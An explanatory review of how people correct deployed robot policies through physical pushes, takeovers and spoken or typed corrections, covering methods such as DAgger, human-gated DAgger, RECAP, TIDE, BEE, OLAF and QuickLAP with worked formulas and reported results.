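# How people correct deployed robots: explicit and implicit feedback

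## Why deployed robots need correcting and how feedback reaches them

Robots that learn from data still make mistakes after training ends, and the people around them often correct those mistakes. Someone in a kitchen might grab a robot's arm before it knocks over a glass, tell the robot to hold a cup lower, press a stop button, or frown. All of these are feedback because a robot could use them to change its behavior. Giving feedback can take attention and effort, though some kinds take almost none and are hard for the robot to interpret.

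Feedback ultimately changes the robot's policy, the program that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. This program is usually a trained neural network. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The policy assigns probabilities to a short sequence of future actions Aₜ, given the observation oₜ at time t (images, the instruction, and the state of the robot's body).

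Most of these policies begin with imitation. People operate the robot, usually by remote control, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. Training then adjusts the network until it reproduces those actions, a method called behaviour cloning. Adapting a general model to one new task typically takes hundreds of demonstrations, according to Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, and even hundreds leave gaps.

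### Why a policy trained on demonstrations goes wrong

Skilled demonstrators rarely make bad grasps, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from one. The trained policy does make bad grasps. If the gripper closes a centimetre off-centre, the cup hangs at an angle and the camera image resembles nothing in the training data, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this mismatch between training and deployment data covariate shift. The resulting build-up of mistakes is the compounding-error problem.

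*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a policy's mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations an expert meets. A first mistake can carry the robot into unfamiliar situations, where the policy may err at every remaining step. Over T steps, there are T chances for that first mistake, each with probability of about ε, and each can lead to up to T further mistakes. The expected total can therefore reach T²ε, compared with Tε if mistakes didn't compound. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that means 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. This is the worst case, but it does occur in some problems.

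Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learned policy run, asks the expert for the right action in each state the robot reaches, and retrains on all the data gathered so far. The extra cost then grows roughly as uTε, with ε now measured in the states that the policy reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. This is the mathematical case for correcting robots while they run, because the corrections cover states that the demonstrations missed.

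For robots, the original bound may understate the error, since it suits discrete choices better than movements. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, the error in use can exceed the error in training by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps disturbances on its own. The result covers every method that learns from expert data alone and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. Policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or sample actions from a richer distribution (diffusion policies) can avoid this exponential growth, as can training on demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out.

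Chunking is now standard in VLAs that handle objects, which gives current robots some protection against compounding errors. It is less clear how much of their remaining failure comes from these errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examined how success depends on the number of actions a policy executes before it takes a new observation. Compounding errors played a significant part with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations, but did not alone explain the pattern.

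Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. A robot can also execute a task flawlessly and still do the wrong thing for its user, because general training data can't show what that particular person wants. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a researcher in human-robot interaction at Yale, points out that someone who loves to cook may want a robot only to wash up, while someone who hates cooking may want it to make the whole meal.

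### The correction loop

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a running example in which a robot arm carries a full mug of coffee from a cabinet down to a table while its owner sits nearby. The arm carries the mug higher above the table than the owner would like.

An owner has to notice a problem before correcting it, which takes attention even on days when nothing goes wrong. People can see problems that sensors miss. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a gripper that released an object too far above a surface because of a depth-estimation error. A person can spot that gap at once, but it is difficult to detect from camera images. People also respond to more than failure. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked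 how they would help. In their 204 answers, participants responded to progress as well as errors, and distinguished one-off glitches from recurring behavior.

An owner who notices a problem may push the arm down, take over with a controller, say "lower", or press a button that means "bad". Participants in the study by Hilpert and colleagues also proposed giving the robot information, such as a map of the room, and some chose to hold back so that it could learn undisturbed. Their answers came from a questionnaire, which cannot establish whether people would act the same way beside a real arm. If they do, people who stay silent will sometimes be trying to help the robot learn rather than judging its performance.

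Now the robot has to interpret the signal. A downward push might mean "closer to the table", "slower" or "away from my face". Losey and colleagues approach this through a reward function, a numerical score for the robot's behaviour, which they build as a weighted sum of features:

r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ lists measurable features, each scaled from 0 to 1, such as how upright the mug is and how close it is to the table. The weights θ measure how much the owner cares about each feature. The last term subtracts a penalty for the owner's effort u in pushing the robot, since the owner would rather not push. The robot can compute φ for any path, but only the owner knows θ.

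Suppose the owner's weights are 3 for uprightness and 1 for closeness. A high, level path with features 1.0 and 0.2 scores 3.2. A lower path that tilts the mug, with features 0.8 and 0.7, scores 3.1, so this owner would accept the extra height to keep the coffee in the mug. The robot interprets a push by revising its estimate of θ, but pushes are imprecise. Pushing a many-jointed arm downwards can easily tilt the mug as well, and a robot that treats every effect of the push as intended will infer that its owner likes tilted mugs. But the imprecision is not uniform. *BEE* (2026), a method for training VLAs with human help, builds on the observation that corrections are reliable along some dimensions of movement and variable along others.

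The robot's response to a correction can be temporary or lasting. Under impedance control, the usual scheme for robots that people touch, the arm behaves like a spring around its planned path. It yields when the owner pushes it but returns to the old height when released, so the owner has to push again. Corrections are also temporary under shared control, in which the person and robot take turns leading. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that the user can correct the motion this way without altering the robot's long-term behaviour. A lasting correction may change the robot's estimate of θ, in which case the robot replans the rest of the carry at a lower height and also stays lower over a second table. It may also change the training data for the next version of the policy.

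A correction may also add a rule, along with a condition for when the rule applies. In *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a person takes over and also describes the problem in words, for instance that the mug should stay upright when the robot places it on a plate. The system turns this into a penalty for tilting and a gate that applies the penalty only during placement, so that the robot can still tilt the mug to pour. The VLA is unchanged. It proposes several candidate movements, and the system executes the one with the lowest penalty. With five to eight corrections per task, the method reached 61.0% task progress on real robots, against 35.1% for the next-best method.

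### Explicit and implicit feedback

Feedback is explicit when a person deliberately signals to a robot to change what it does. It is implicit when the person does not mean to teach the robot, but the robot infers from their behaviour what they want or what they think of its actions. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) classes evaluations, preferences and demonstrations as explicit, and non-verbal behaviour as implicit. A person who moves aside an object that a robot has just handed over gives implicit feedback, since the gesture suggests that it was the wrong object for that moment.

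Explicit and implicit feedback can also be separated by how much interpretation a signal needs. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of systems for joint creative work by people and AI, counts an intent as explicit if the user states its content directly and as implicit if the system must infer it. For many signals, this test gives the same result as asking whether the signal is deliberate. Pressing a "good job" button is deliberate and easy to interpret, whereas a facial expression is often neither. Candon recalls an online study in which people played a version of Space Invaders with an artificial partner. One player looked confused and upset because she had just lost her first life, but a simple system would have logged her expression as criticism of the partner.

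The tests classify the same feedback differently often enough to cause confusion in the literature. The push on the mug is deliberate, but the robot has to infer what it meant, and Losey and colleagues describe physical interaction as implicit communication. Speech is also hard to classify, since "good job, robot" means the opposite in a sarcastic tone, and Candon is unsure whether language is explicit or implicit.

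A takeover can give explicit and implicit feedback at once. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) describes an expert watching a self-driving rally car. When the car starts to skid off the track, the expert takes control, steers it back and returns control to the car. The expert steers to control the car, but the timing of the takeover also shows that the expert judged the situation to have become bad, and the stretches without a takeover suggest that the driving there was good enough.

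The robot's behaviour before a correction and the person's actions after stepping in seem to carry different information. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 876 corrections from 120 people. The robot's behaviour beforehand strongly predicted when a correction would come, while what people did after stepping in was particularly useful for inferring their goal.

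Implicit feedback appeals to designers because it requires so little effort from people. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feeding robot whose user wears glasses that sense head motion and the vibrations of chewing and speech, so the user doesn't have to signal for each bite. All seven comments about workload described less of it, which is encouraging, though seven is a small number. But when a system misreads cues, the user has to monitor it. One participant reported having to stay vigilant because the system sometimes failed to register chewing.

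### Turning behaviour into evidence

Whichever channel a signal arrives through, the robot needs some rule for how much to believe it. People push clumsily, press the wrong button and change their minds. The usual answer is the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations, comparisons, pushes, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off all fit one form, in which P(choice) is proportional to exp(β × reward). In full:

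P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The reliability parameter β measures how closely a person's choices follow their preferences. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they come to pick the best option almost every time.

When two options have rewards of 1 and 0, the chance that a person chooses the better one is exp(β) ÷ (exp(β) + 1). The robot can use the same formula to infer a preference from a choice. Suppose it starts out thinking its owner is equally likely to prefer the low path or the high one, and gives the preferred path a reward of 1 and the other 0. If the owner picks the low path once, Bayes' rule raises the robot's confidence that the owner prefers the low path from 50% to the figure in the second column below. Each further choice of the low path multiplies the odds by exp(β), and each choice of the high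 path divides them by the same amount, so the robot's confidence depends on how many more times the owner has chosen one path than the other.

| β | Chance of choosing the better option | Lead needed for 95% confidence | Choices after which to expect that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 30 | about 600 |
| 1 | 73% | 3 | 6 or 7 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1 | 1 |

How much a robot learns from one choice between two options therefore depends on β, which it cannot see, multiplied by the gap in reward between them. One choice can teach it nearly everything about the question or nearly nothing, and even a very reliable person teaches little when the two paths are almost equally good. Guessing β too high is dangerous because it makes the robot overconfident. If the owner behaves as β = 1 describes and the robot assumes β = 10, a single choice leaves the robot more than 99.9% sure of a conclusion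 that will be wrong about 27% of the time. Even with β set correctly, the robot may need a lot of feedback. Bıyık observes that easy kinds, such as comparisons and ratings, each provide little information, so a robot may need many more of them than it would need demonstrations.

The sum in the formula runs over all the options, but nobody has listed the options for an implicit choice. When a person hits the off switch, Jeon and colleagues assume the person chose between switching the robot off and doing nothing. They translate these options into two paths that the reward function can score, one where the robot stops where it is and one where it carries on as planned. They warn that a wrong guess about the options can lead to a worse inference about the reward. For example, suppose the mug's owner is across the room with only a remote stop button. If the robot counts pushing it among the owner's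 options, it will conclude that the owner preferred no coffee to coffee carried a little lower, even though the owner had no way to choose the lower path. A higher β would make the robot more confident in this wrong conclusion.

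## Taking over control to show the robot what to do

With a controller, the mug's owner can show the robot a lower path, whereas a stop button can only halt it. In an intervention, the owner takes control of the running robot, corrects its movement and hands control back. The recording of those few seconds is a short demonstration that starts where the policy made a mistake.

### From labelling every step to taking the wheel

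Researchers first collected such corrections without any takeover. In DAgger, the expert only labels the states that the robot visits. Ross and colleagues tested this with a human expert in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space, where a badly steered kart falls off. Training on more of the expert's own laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly alike. Each round of DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

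DAgger was also tested on Super Mario Bros. A policy trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. The expert was a planning program, which can label thousands of states without tiring. People are less suited to the job, especially when the robot is a car and they have to label by turning a steering wheel that has no effect.

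*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that drivers give worse labels when their steering doesn't control the car, because they steer by watching how the car responds. DAgger can also execute the driver's action at some steps, chosen by a weighted coin toss, but then the wheel works only intermittently, which feels to the driver like a lag. Pilots who notice that an automatic system has reduced their control often overcorrect, and drivers may do the same.

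Their alternative, human-gated DAgger, lets the policy drive until the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over and keeps sole control until the car is safe again. In symbols:

executed action = g × (person's action) + (1 − g) × (policy's action)

Here g is 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. In DAgger, a coin toss sets g at every step, whereas in the human-gated version the person sets it and holds it at 1 for as long as the rescue takes. The system adds only these rescues to the training data. This kind of correction is easier to give because the person drives with a wheel that responds normally, and only watches while the policy is driving well. In the test car, the driver took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button.

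The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Kelly and colleagues gave each method the same starting policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and then about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated policy improved faster and more steadily than the others. The DAgger policy became unstable in later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag was spoiling the labels, though they did not test this separately. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the policy trained by plain behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. The researchers caution that these drives were too few to be statistically convincing. The method also needs a person who can spot danger and react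 quickly, so it does not suit tasks where failures happen before a person can react.

The takeovers also helped map where the policy was unreliable. The policy was a group of networks, and the system recorded how much their outputs disagreed whenever the driver took over. Kelly and colleagues set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of these readings. Simulated cars that started in situations above the threshold had about 12 times the collision rate of cars that started below it. A robot could use such a threshold to request help, which would make the handover robot-gated.

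### The jump at handover

Taking over a robot hand is harder than taking over a steering wheel, because the operator's hand may not start in the same position as the robot's. In ordinary teleoperation, the robot hand copies the pose of the operator's hand. If the robot is holding a drill and the operator takes over with open fingers, the robot hand snaps open and drops the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a gesture jump in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. Their robot has two arms and two hands with 21 joints each, so its pose can differ from the operator's in many ways.

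Their remedy is to copy the operator's movement since the takeover instead of the pose:

robot fingertip now − robot fingertip at takeover ≈ operator's fingertip now − operator's fingertip at takeover

If the operator has not moved, both sides are zero and the robot keeps its grip. At each step, the software finds the joint angles that best satisfy this relation while keeping the thumb and fingers aligned for pinching, preventing collisions between parts of the hand and limiting sudden changes. For the arms, it adds the speed of the operator's wrist to the policy's planned motion, so the correction fades once the wrist is still. The operator can take over fully or use a copilot mode, in which the policy remains the main controller and the operator makes small adjustments.

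In a test with a bread clip, the average jump in the hand's joint commands fell by 99.8% compared with switching directly to teleoperation. The method also made the robot easier to use after the switch. Two operators picked up and placed small parts in 42.8 seconds on average, compared with 52.9 seconds with teleoperation. Li and colleagues report 87.5% fewer grasp failures, a drop from eight to one over ten trials. However, copying movements made fine control harder. Operators pressed the drill's trigger in eight of ten trials, compared with ten of ten under teleoperation, because they could not feel the trigger and the robot's fingers no longer matched their own exactly.

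Smoother takeovers also produced useful training data. Li and colleagues started with a VLA trained on 20 hours of teleoperation, added one hour of either more teleoperation or interventions, and tested the resulting policies on three long two-handed tasks. Adding interventions improved performance by 19% on average over adding teleoperation. Copilot data generally worked best, which they attribute to the policy staying in control, since this keeps the recorded states close to those it reaches alone. They scored each policy over only ten runs, so the advantage of copilot mode over full takeover is less certain than that of interventions over more teleoperation.

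### Learning from the robot's own attempts as well

Human-gated DAgger discards everything the robot does while it is in control. Once a policy works most of the time, this wastes a lot of data, including failures the robot could learn to avoid. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe RECAP, which trains a VLA on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts together. They work at Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose robot models.

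The robot first attempts a task many times, and an operator watches some of the attempts and steps in where needed. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. From these marks the system trains a value function, a second network that looks at the camera images and predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds. It expresses the answer as a negative number, so a robot with 100 steps to go has a value of −100, and failed attempts get a very low value. (In practice, the system rescales the values to lie between −1 and 0.)

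The value function lets the system calculate whether a stretch of behaviour went better or worse than expected. Each step costs 1, so over N steps:

advantage = −N + (value after N steps) − (value now)

Suppose the value function predicts that a half-folded shirt needs 100 more steps. The robot works for 50 steps, and the prediction drops to 30. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, meaning the robot has saved 20 steps. If the prediction had dropped only to 80, the advantage would have been −30.

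The system turns this number into a text label, "Advantage: positive" if it exceeds the task's threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise, and feeds the label to the VLA alongside the images and the instruction. The VLA trains on all the data, good and bad, and learns how behaviour differs between the two labels. When the robot is working, the label is always positive. This is simpler than most reinforcement learning for such large models, because the VLA still learns by imitation and the label separates what to imitate from what to avoid.

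RECAP makes an exception for human corrections, which it labels positive whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues found this useful in practice. One possible reason is that a good correction could otherwise get a negative label. For example, suppose a sleeve is about to catch on the gripper, but the value function doesn't reflect the danger and still predicts 100 steps to go. The operator takes over and spends 50 steps freeing the sleeve, which leaves the shirt where it was, with 100 steps to go. The advantage is −50 − 100 + 100 = −50, so an excellent rescue would be labeled negative. Labeling every correction positive prevents that error, but it also gives a clumsy rescue the same label as a good one. Amin and colleagues say the choice is reasonable if experts always correct well.

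The researchers write that taking over disrupts the robot's run, and that even expert operators cannot keep the quality of their interventions consistent. They also write that interventions do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. In their view, corrections are mainly useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it would not have found alone, while the robot's own practice refines the details.

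Amin and colleagues compared the final model on real robots with a version that had learned from demonstrations but had not yet practised. Practice more than doubled successes per hour on two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making a double espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. They measured laundry performance on button-up shirts, which are among the hardest items. The final model succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. It also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes for use in a factory. Each round of training on the boxes used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with interventions. Throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second.

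It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the corrections. On an easier laundry task, folding T-shirts and shorts, the robot improved its throughput by 50% over two rounds without corrections. In another test, also without corrections, it learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. Practice alone can evidently improve a policy a great deal once it is reasonably good. Corrections should matter more when the robot rarely succeeds by itself, but Amin and colleagues did not run the box or espresso tasks without them.

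An independent team had less success with RECAP. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted it to a humanoid robot that moves bags of chips from a box to a supermarket shelf. They too labelled every human correction positive. Over 50 trials at each stage, the success rate rose from 32% to 42% after one round, then fell to 22% after a second. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap heavily, so the initial gain may be chance. The evidence for the later drop is somewhat stronger.

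Sala Sisó and colleagues think the robot's own attempts came to dominate the training data, which narrowed its behaviour. The value function also assigned the highest value to having just placed a bag, so the movements that took the robot back for the next one got negative labels. The original policy could restock four bags in a row, but both retrained versions stopped after one. The team had 81 demonstrations and 116 attempts by the robot, far less data than Physical Intelligence had. Its humanoid also shifts its feet and balance as it works, so similar situations look different each time. Any of these could explain the weaker result.

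### Updating the policy during the session

RECAP collects a batch of attempts, retrains and then redeploys, so an operator who corrects a mistake in the morning may have to keep correcting it all afternoon. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called TIDE that retrains while the robot works. It produces an updated policy after every five successful episodes, and the robot switches to it at the start of the next episode. The whole session took less than an hour for each task, with training running on eight high-end processors.

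TIDE labels each piece of behaviour by its source and has no value function. The policy plans in chunks of 50 actions, and a chunk counts as "human" if the operator performed all 50 and as "policy" if the robot did. The system drops chunks that contain both, which removes the handover from this part of the training. It also balances the two sources, so that a few seconds of correction are not outweighed by many minutes of routine operation. When the robot acts alone, the system sets the label to "human", much as RECAP sets its own to "positive".

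The label records who acted but not how well. TIDE keeps an episode only if the operator confirms that it ended in success, so the policy never trains on failures, though it can train on a clumsy correction if the task eventually succeeds. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only successes may bias the data.

They tested TIDE on a two-armed robot with four tasks: inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a metal chain into a box. Each policy made 20 attempts per task without human help. TIDE made more progress on every task than the starting policy, and more than a policy trained on a matching amount of new demonstrations. The most informative comparison was with a policy that stayed fixed while people corrected it and was trained on the resulting data afterwards. TIDE inserted the bit as many times as that policy, and succeeded once more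 on each towel task and twice more on the chain task. With 20 attempts each, these differences are too small to show that either is better. TIDE's advantage is that the policy improves while people are still correcting it.

If the policy improves earlier, the operator should have less work. Gu and colleagues show this trend only for bit insertion, where the intervention ratio fell after the early part of the session. This is consistent with an improving policy, but they note that other changes over time could also contribute. In total, the operator controlled only 1,432 of 38,839 recorded steps (3.7%), or about 48 seconds of correction at 30 steps a second.

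The source labels seem to matter. In a further test on bit insertion, where each attempt has two milestones (picking up the bit and inserting it), TIDE reached 32 of 40 milestones (80%). It reached 26 (65%) without the labels and 27 (67.5%) when it trained only on human chunks from the session. Adding the robot's own behaviour to the corrections therefore helped only when it was labelled. The gap is modest and comes from a single session on a single task.

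### How far to trust the person's action

Human-gated DAgger copies the person's action, RECAP labels it positive, and TIDE has the policy behave as the person did. All three treat the correction as something to reproduce, but it may not be worth reproducing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their correction data contain poor recoveries and "panic-induced noise". Someone who takes over while an object is falling has little time to choose the best movement.

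In the most direct test, *BEE* took a VLA that plugged in a phone charger 90% of the time and used DAgger to train it to imitate an operator's corrections. Success fell to 63.3%. Bad corrections could explain the drop, but retraining a large model on a small amount of unusual data can also damage skills it already had. The experiment does not separate these causes, and it covers only one task.

BEE itself leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small additional policy to adjust the VLA's proposed actions. A separate correction model studies the operator's interventions. For any situation and proposed action, it predicts what the person would do instead and how much that correction tends to vary, separately for each dimension of movement, such as the angle of one joint. The small policy then learns by reinforcement learning to complete the task, within a limit on how far it can depart from the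 predicted correction:

departure = average over all dimensions of (policy's action − predicted human action)² ÷ σ²

Here σ is the predicted spread of the person's corrections in that dimension. If the policy's action differs from the predicted human action by 0.2 in one joint, that joint contributes 4 to the average when σ is 0.1 but only 0.44 when σ is 0.3. In the phone-charging data, the spread was about three times as large in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one, so the same difference counted about nine times as much in the most consistent joint. The policy therefore has to stay close to the person's actions in joints where the person is consistent, and has more room to find better actions in the others.

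The developers compared BEE with two other methods that leave the VLA unchanged. RLT also learns from interventions, but replaces the VLA's proposal with the human action in its training data without accounting for how reliable that action is. DSRL uses no interventions and searches for better behaviour by altering the random noise from which the VLA generates its actions. Every method had the same total number of episodes on the robot, and the table shows success over 60 trials per task.

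| Task | Starting VLA | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Snack hanging | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Cloth aligning | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Bowl placing (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

The gain on snack hanging is the most striking, since the starting VLA never succeeded. For phone charging and cloth aligning, the figures cover only the final, most delicate phase. RLT has no public code, so BEE's developers built their own version. With about three times as much data, it reached 96.7% on phone charging, so its low score on that task reflects slow learning more than a limit on what it can learn. BEE still needed plenty of help during training. The operator was in control 30.5% of the time on average and 65.3% on cloth aligning, compared with an average of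 49.0% for RLT.

A second experiment provides more evidence against copying corrections. When the developers removed the correction model and trained the small policy directly on the raw corrections, success on snack hanging dropped sharply. The large VLA was frozen in both versions, so damage to its existing skills cannot explain the drop. The corrections must have been poor targets, at least for a policy that tries to match them in every dimension.

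When a person's corrections vary in one dimension because several positions work equally well, giving the policy freedom there does no harm. But a person can be consistently wrong. If an operator always approached the socket from slightly too high, σ would be small, and BEE would hold the policy most tightly to that habit. The developers leave training with several operators to future work. It would be a useful check, since habits that differ between people would show up as variation.

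Even a perfect correction may be right only in the situation where the person gave it. Bahety and colleagues fine-tuned a VLA on five to eight corrections per task in simulated kitchens, using a version of human-gated DAgger. This helped when the robot faced the same starting scene again, but not when the objects were in new positions or the kitchen was different. For example, lifting a mug ten centimetres might clear the edge of one coffee machine, but another machine may need a different height. Methods such as RLIF, Sirius and Expert Intervention Learning use the timing of the intervention as well as the corrective movement, while Bahety and colleagues try to infer why the person intervened.

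Their system turns each correction into a rule about the objects involved, as in the earlier example of keeping a mug upright. On a task that involves setting a mug in a coffee machine, it reached 84% success in new arrangements after eight corrections, compared with 28% for copying the actions from at least as many corrections. In a separate test, the system learned from a single correction a rule to avoid hitting the machine's steam handle, and it avoided the handle in all ten new scenes. Since the system also had the operator's explanations, the comparison cannot show how much of the advantage came from the explanations and how much from the rules.

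## Correcting a robot in words

Taking over requires a controller and some skill in using it. The mug's owner may have neither, but can still say "a bit lower". The phrase contains no joint angles, so the system has to turn it into something that can change the robot's behaviour. It might become a new instruction, a new label for something the robot has just done, or a change to the reward function or the movement itself.

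### Replacing the current instruction

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, gave a two-armed robot two policies. Every four seconds, a high-level policy looks at recent camera images and picks a short command, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy reads the command along with the current images and joint positions, and moves the arms. When a person speaks, their words replace the command:

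command = the person's words if they intervene, otherwise the high-level policy's choice

This works like the switch in human-gated DAgger, except that the person supplies a sentence instead of a movement.

Suppose the robot is packing a pen into a plastic bag and its gripper comes down beside the pen. The person says "stop", then "move to the left". The system encodes the sentence as a list of numbers, which the low-level policy takes as input along with the camera images. The policy then shifts the gripper left and tries again. It can follow such a small correction because it was trained on many like it. The people who recorded the demonstrations said aloud what they were about to do, including when fixing a mistake, so the data pair these phrases with movements.

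To make the correction last, the system saves the camera images together with the person's words, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for reaction time. It then retrains the high-level policy on these pairs and the original data, leaving the low-level policy unchanged. When the robot sees a similar view again, the high-level policy can issue "move to the left" by itself.

Shi and colleagues tested a robot on three long tasks: packing three objects into a bag, making a bag of trail mix and cleaning sweets off a plate. Each evaluation had 20 attempts. Live corrections raised the success rate by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and the stage. After retraining, the robot working alone succeeded 15 to 45 points more often than before. It also began to correct itself, for example by giving itself the instruction "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt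 at a grasp. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics, but operators like them had also recorded the demonstrations, so they may have known which phrases the robot understood.

The robot still failed often when a person chose its commands, and the retrained policy did almost as well as the person. Shi and colleagues conclude that further gains must come from better low-level skills. More recent models have a wider range of such skills. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe talking a robot step by step through a new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They can then use the recorded coaching to train a high-level policy that guides the robot through the task without a person.

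A clear new instruction can still fail if it comes too late. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who change their minds after the robot has executed three chunks of movement. The policy completed the corrected task in only 7% of episodes. It could do the task from the usual starting position, but by then the arm was partway through a different task. When the robot first retraced its movements with the gripper open, success rose to 91%. Retracing only works for reversible mistakes, so it would not help if the robot had already spilled a mug of coffee.

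### Relabelling what the robot has just done

A correction can also change the policy that controls the movements. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents OLAF, a system in which the user presses a stop button and types what the robot should have done. Because people take about one to two seconds to notice a mistake and react, OLAF treats the robot's last actions before the stop as wrong and replaces them in the training data.

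The language model GPT-4 chooses the replacement. It receives the coordinates of the gripper and the objects, the user's sentence, and a list of small movements. In one example, the gripper is at (21, 3, 90), a metal nut is at (−11, 13, 83), and the user types "You should aim at the nut to grasp it." The options include moving 20 units in either direction along each axis. The nut is 32 units away along the first axis but no more than 10 along the others, so moving −20 units along the first axis fits the sentence best.

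OLAF adds the chosen movement to every action in the window before the stop. It then retrains the policy by behaviour cloning on the edited attempts and the original demonstrations. Unlike a takeover, which shows the robot how to recover from a mistake, the edited actions show it how to avoid one.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks. The table shows the average success rate across them when users used only words and never took control.

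| What the policy learned from | Average success |
|---|---|
| The robot's own attempts, unedited | 46.0% |
| Attempts edited by GPT-4 without the user's words | 55.4% |
| Attempts edited using short corrections ("Move closer to the cup") | 57.4% |
| Attempts edited using detailed corrections with a direction | 63.8% |

About half of the gain came without the user's words, mostly on one coffee machine task. GPT-4 already had the goal and the positions of the objects, and the stop button had marked when things went wrong. Short corrections added little, while detailed ones added about eight points.

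On a real arm, relabelling raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% on one task and from 52.9% to 70.6% on another, with 34 attempts each. The user also took over physically in these tests, and the comparison policy learned from the same takeovers. All the typed corrections came from one student with no robotics experience. OLAF also needs the object positions as text and a hand-written prompt for each task.

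### Changing what the robot values

"Move to the left" is useful only when the object is on the left, whereas "Stay away from the cones" applies much more widely and naturally belongs in the reward function. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a sentence of this second kind with a physical correction. If a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone and closer to a puddle, the car might infer from the steering alone that the driver prefers to be near puddles.

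QuickLAP first asks a language model which features the sentence is about. A second request asks how far the weight on each feature should shift, and how confident the model is. The system then updates each weight with one formula:

new weight = old weight + (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) ÷ (Λ × σ² + 1)

Here ΔΦ is the amount by which the physical correction changed the feature, and μ is the shift suggested by the sentence. The uncertainty σ² is small when the sentence is specific. Λ measures how strongly the system keeps the weight near its old value, and is large for features the sentence does not concern. If σ² is close to zero, the weight changes by about μ, so the sentence determines the change. If σ² is very large, the weight changes by about ΔΦ ÷ Λ, which depends on the physical correction.

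For example, suppose the driver's steering raises "distance from cones" by 0.5 and lowers "distance from puddles" by 0.5. Let Λ be 1 for features the sentence is about and 100 for the rest. "Stay far from the cones!" might give μ = 1 and σ² = 0.1 for cones, and μ = 0 and σ² = 4 for puddles. The vaguer "Stay away!" might give μ = 0.2 and σ² = 4 for both.

| Correction | Change in weight on distance from cones | Change in weight on distance from puddles |
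|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Steering and "Stay away!" | +0.44 | −0.36 |
| Steering and "Stay far from the cones!" | +0.95 | about 0 |

The specific sentence almost removes the mistake about puddles, while the vague one leaves most of it in place.

Abi Nader and colleagues measured the error between the learned weights and the true ones, and reported an overall reduction of more than 70%. Compared with learning from physical corrections alone, error fell by 56% for a simulated robot arm and by 87% in a driving scene with a cone and a puddle. In simulation, updating from the language estimate alone worked about as well as using both signals, because the simulated sentences corresponded directly to features.

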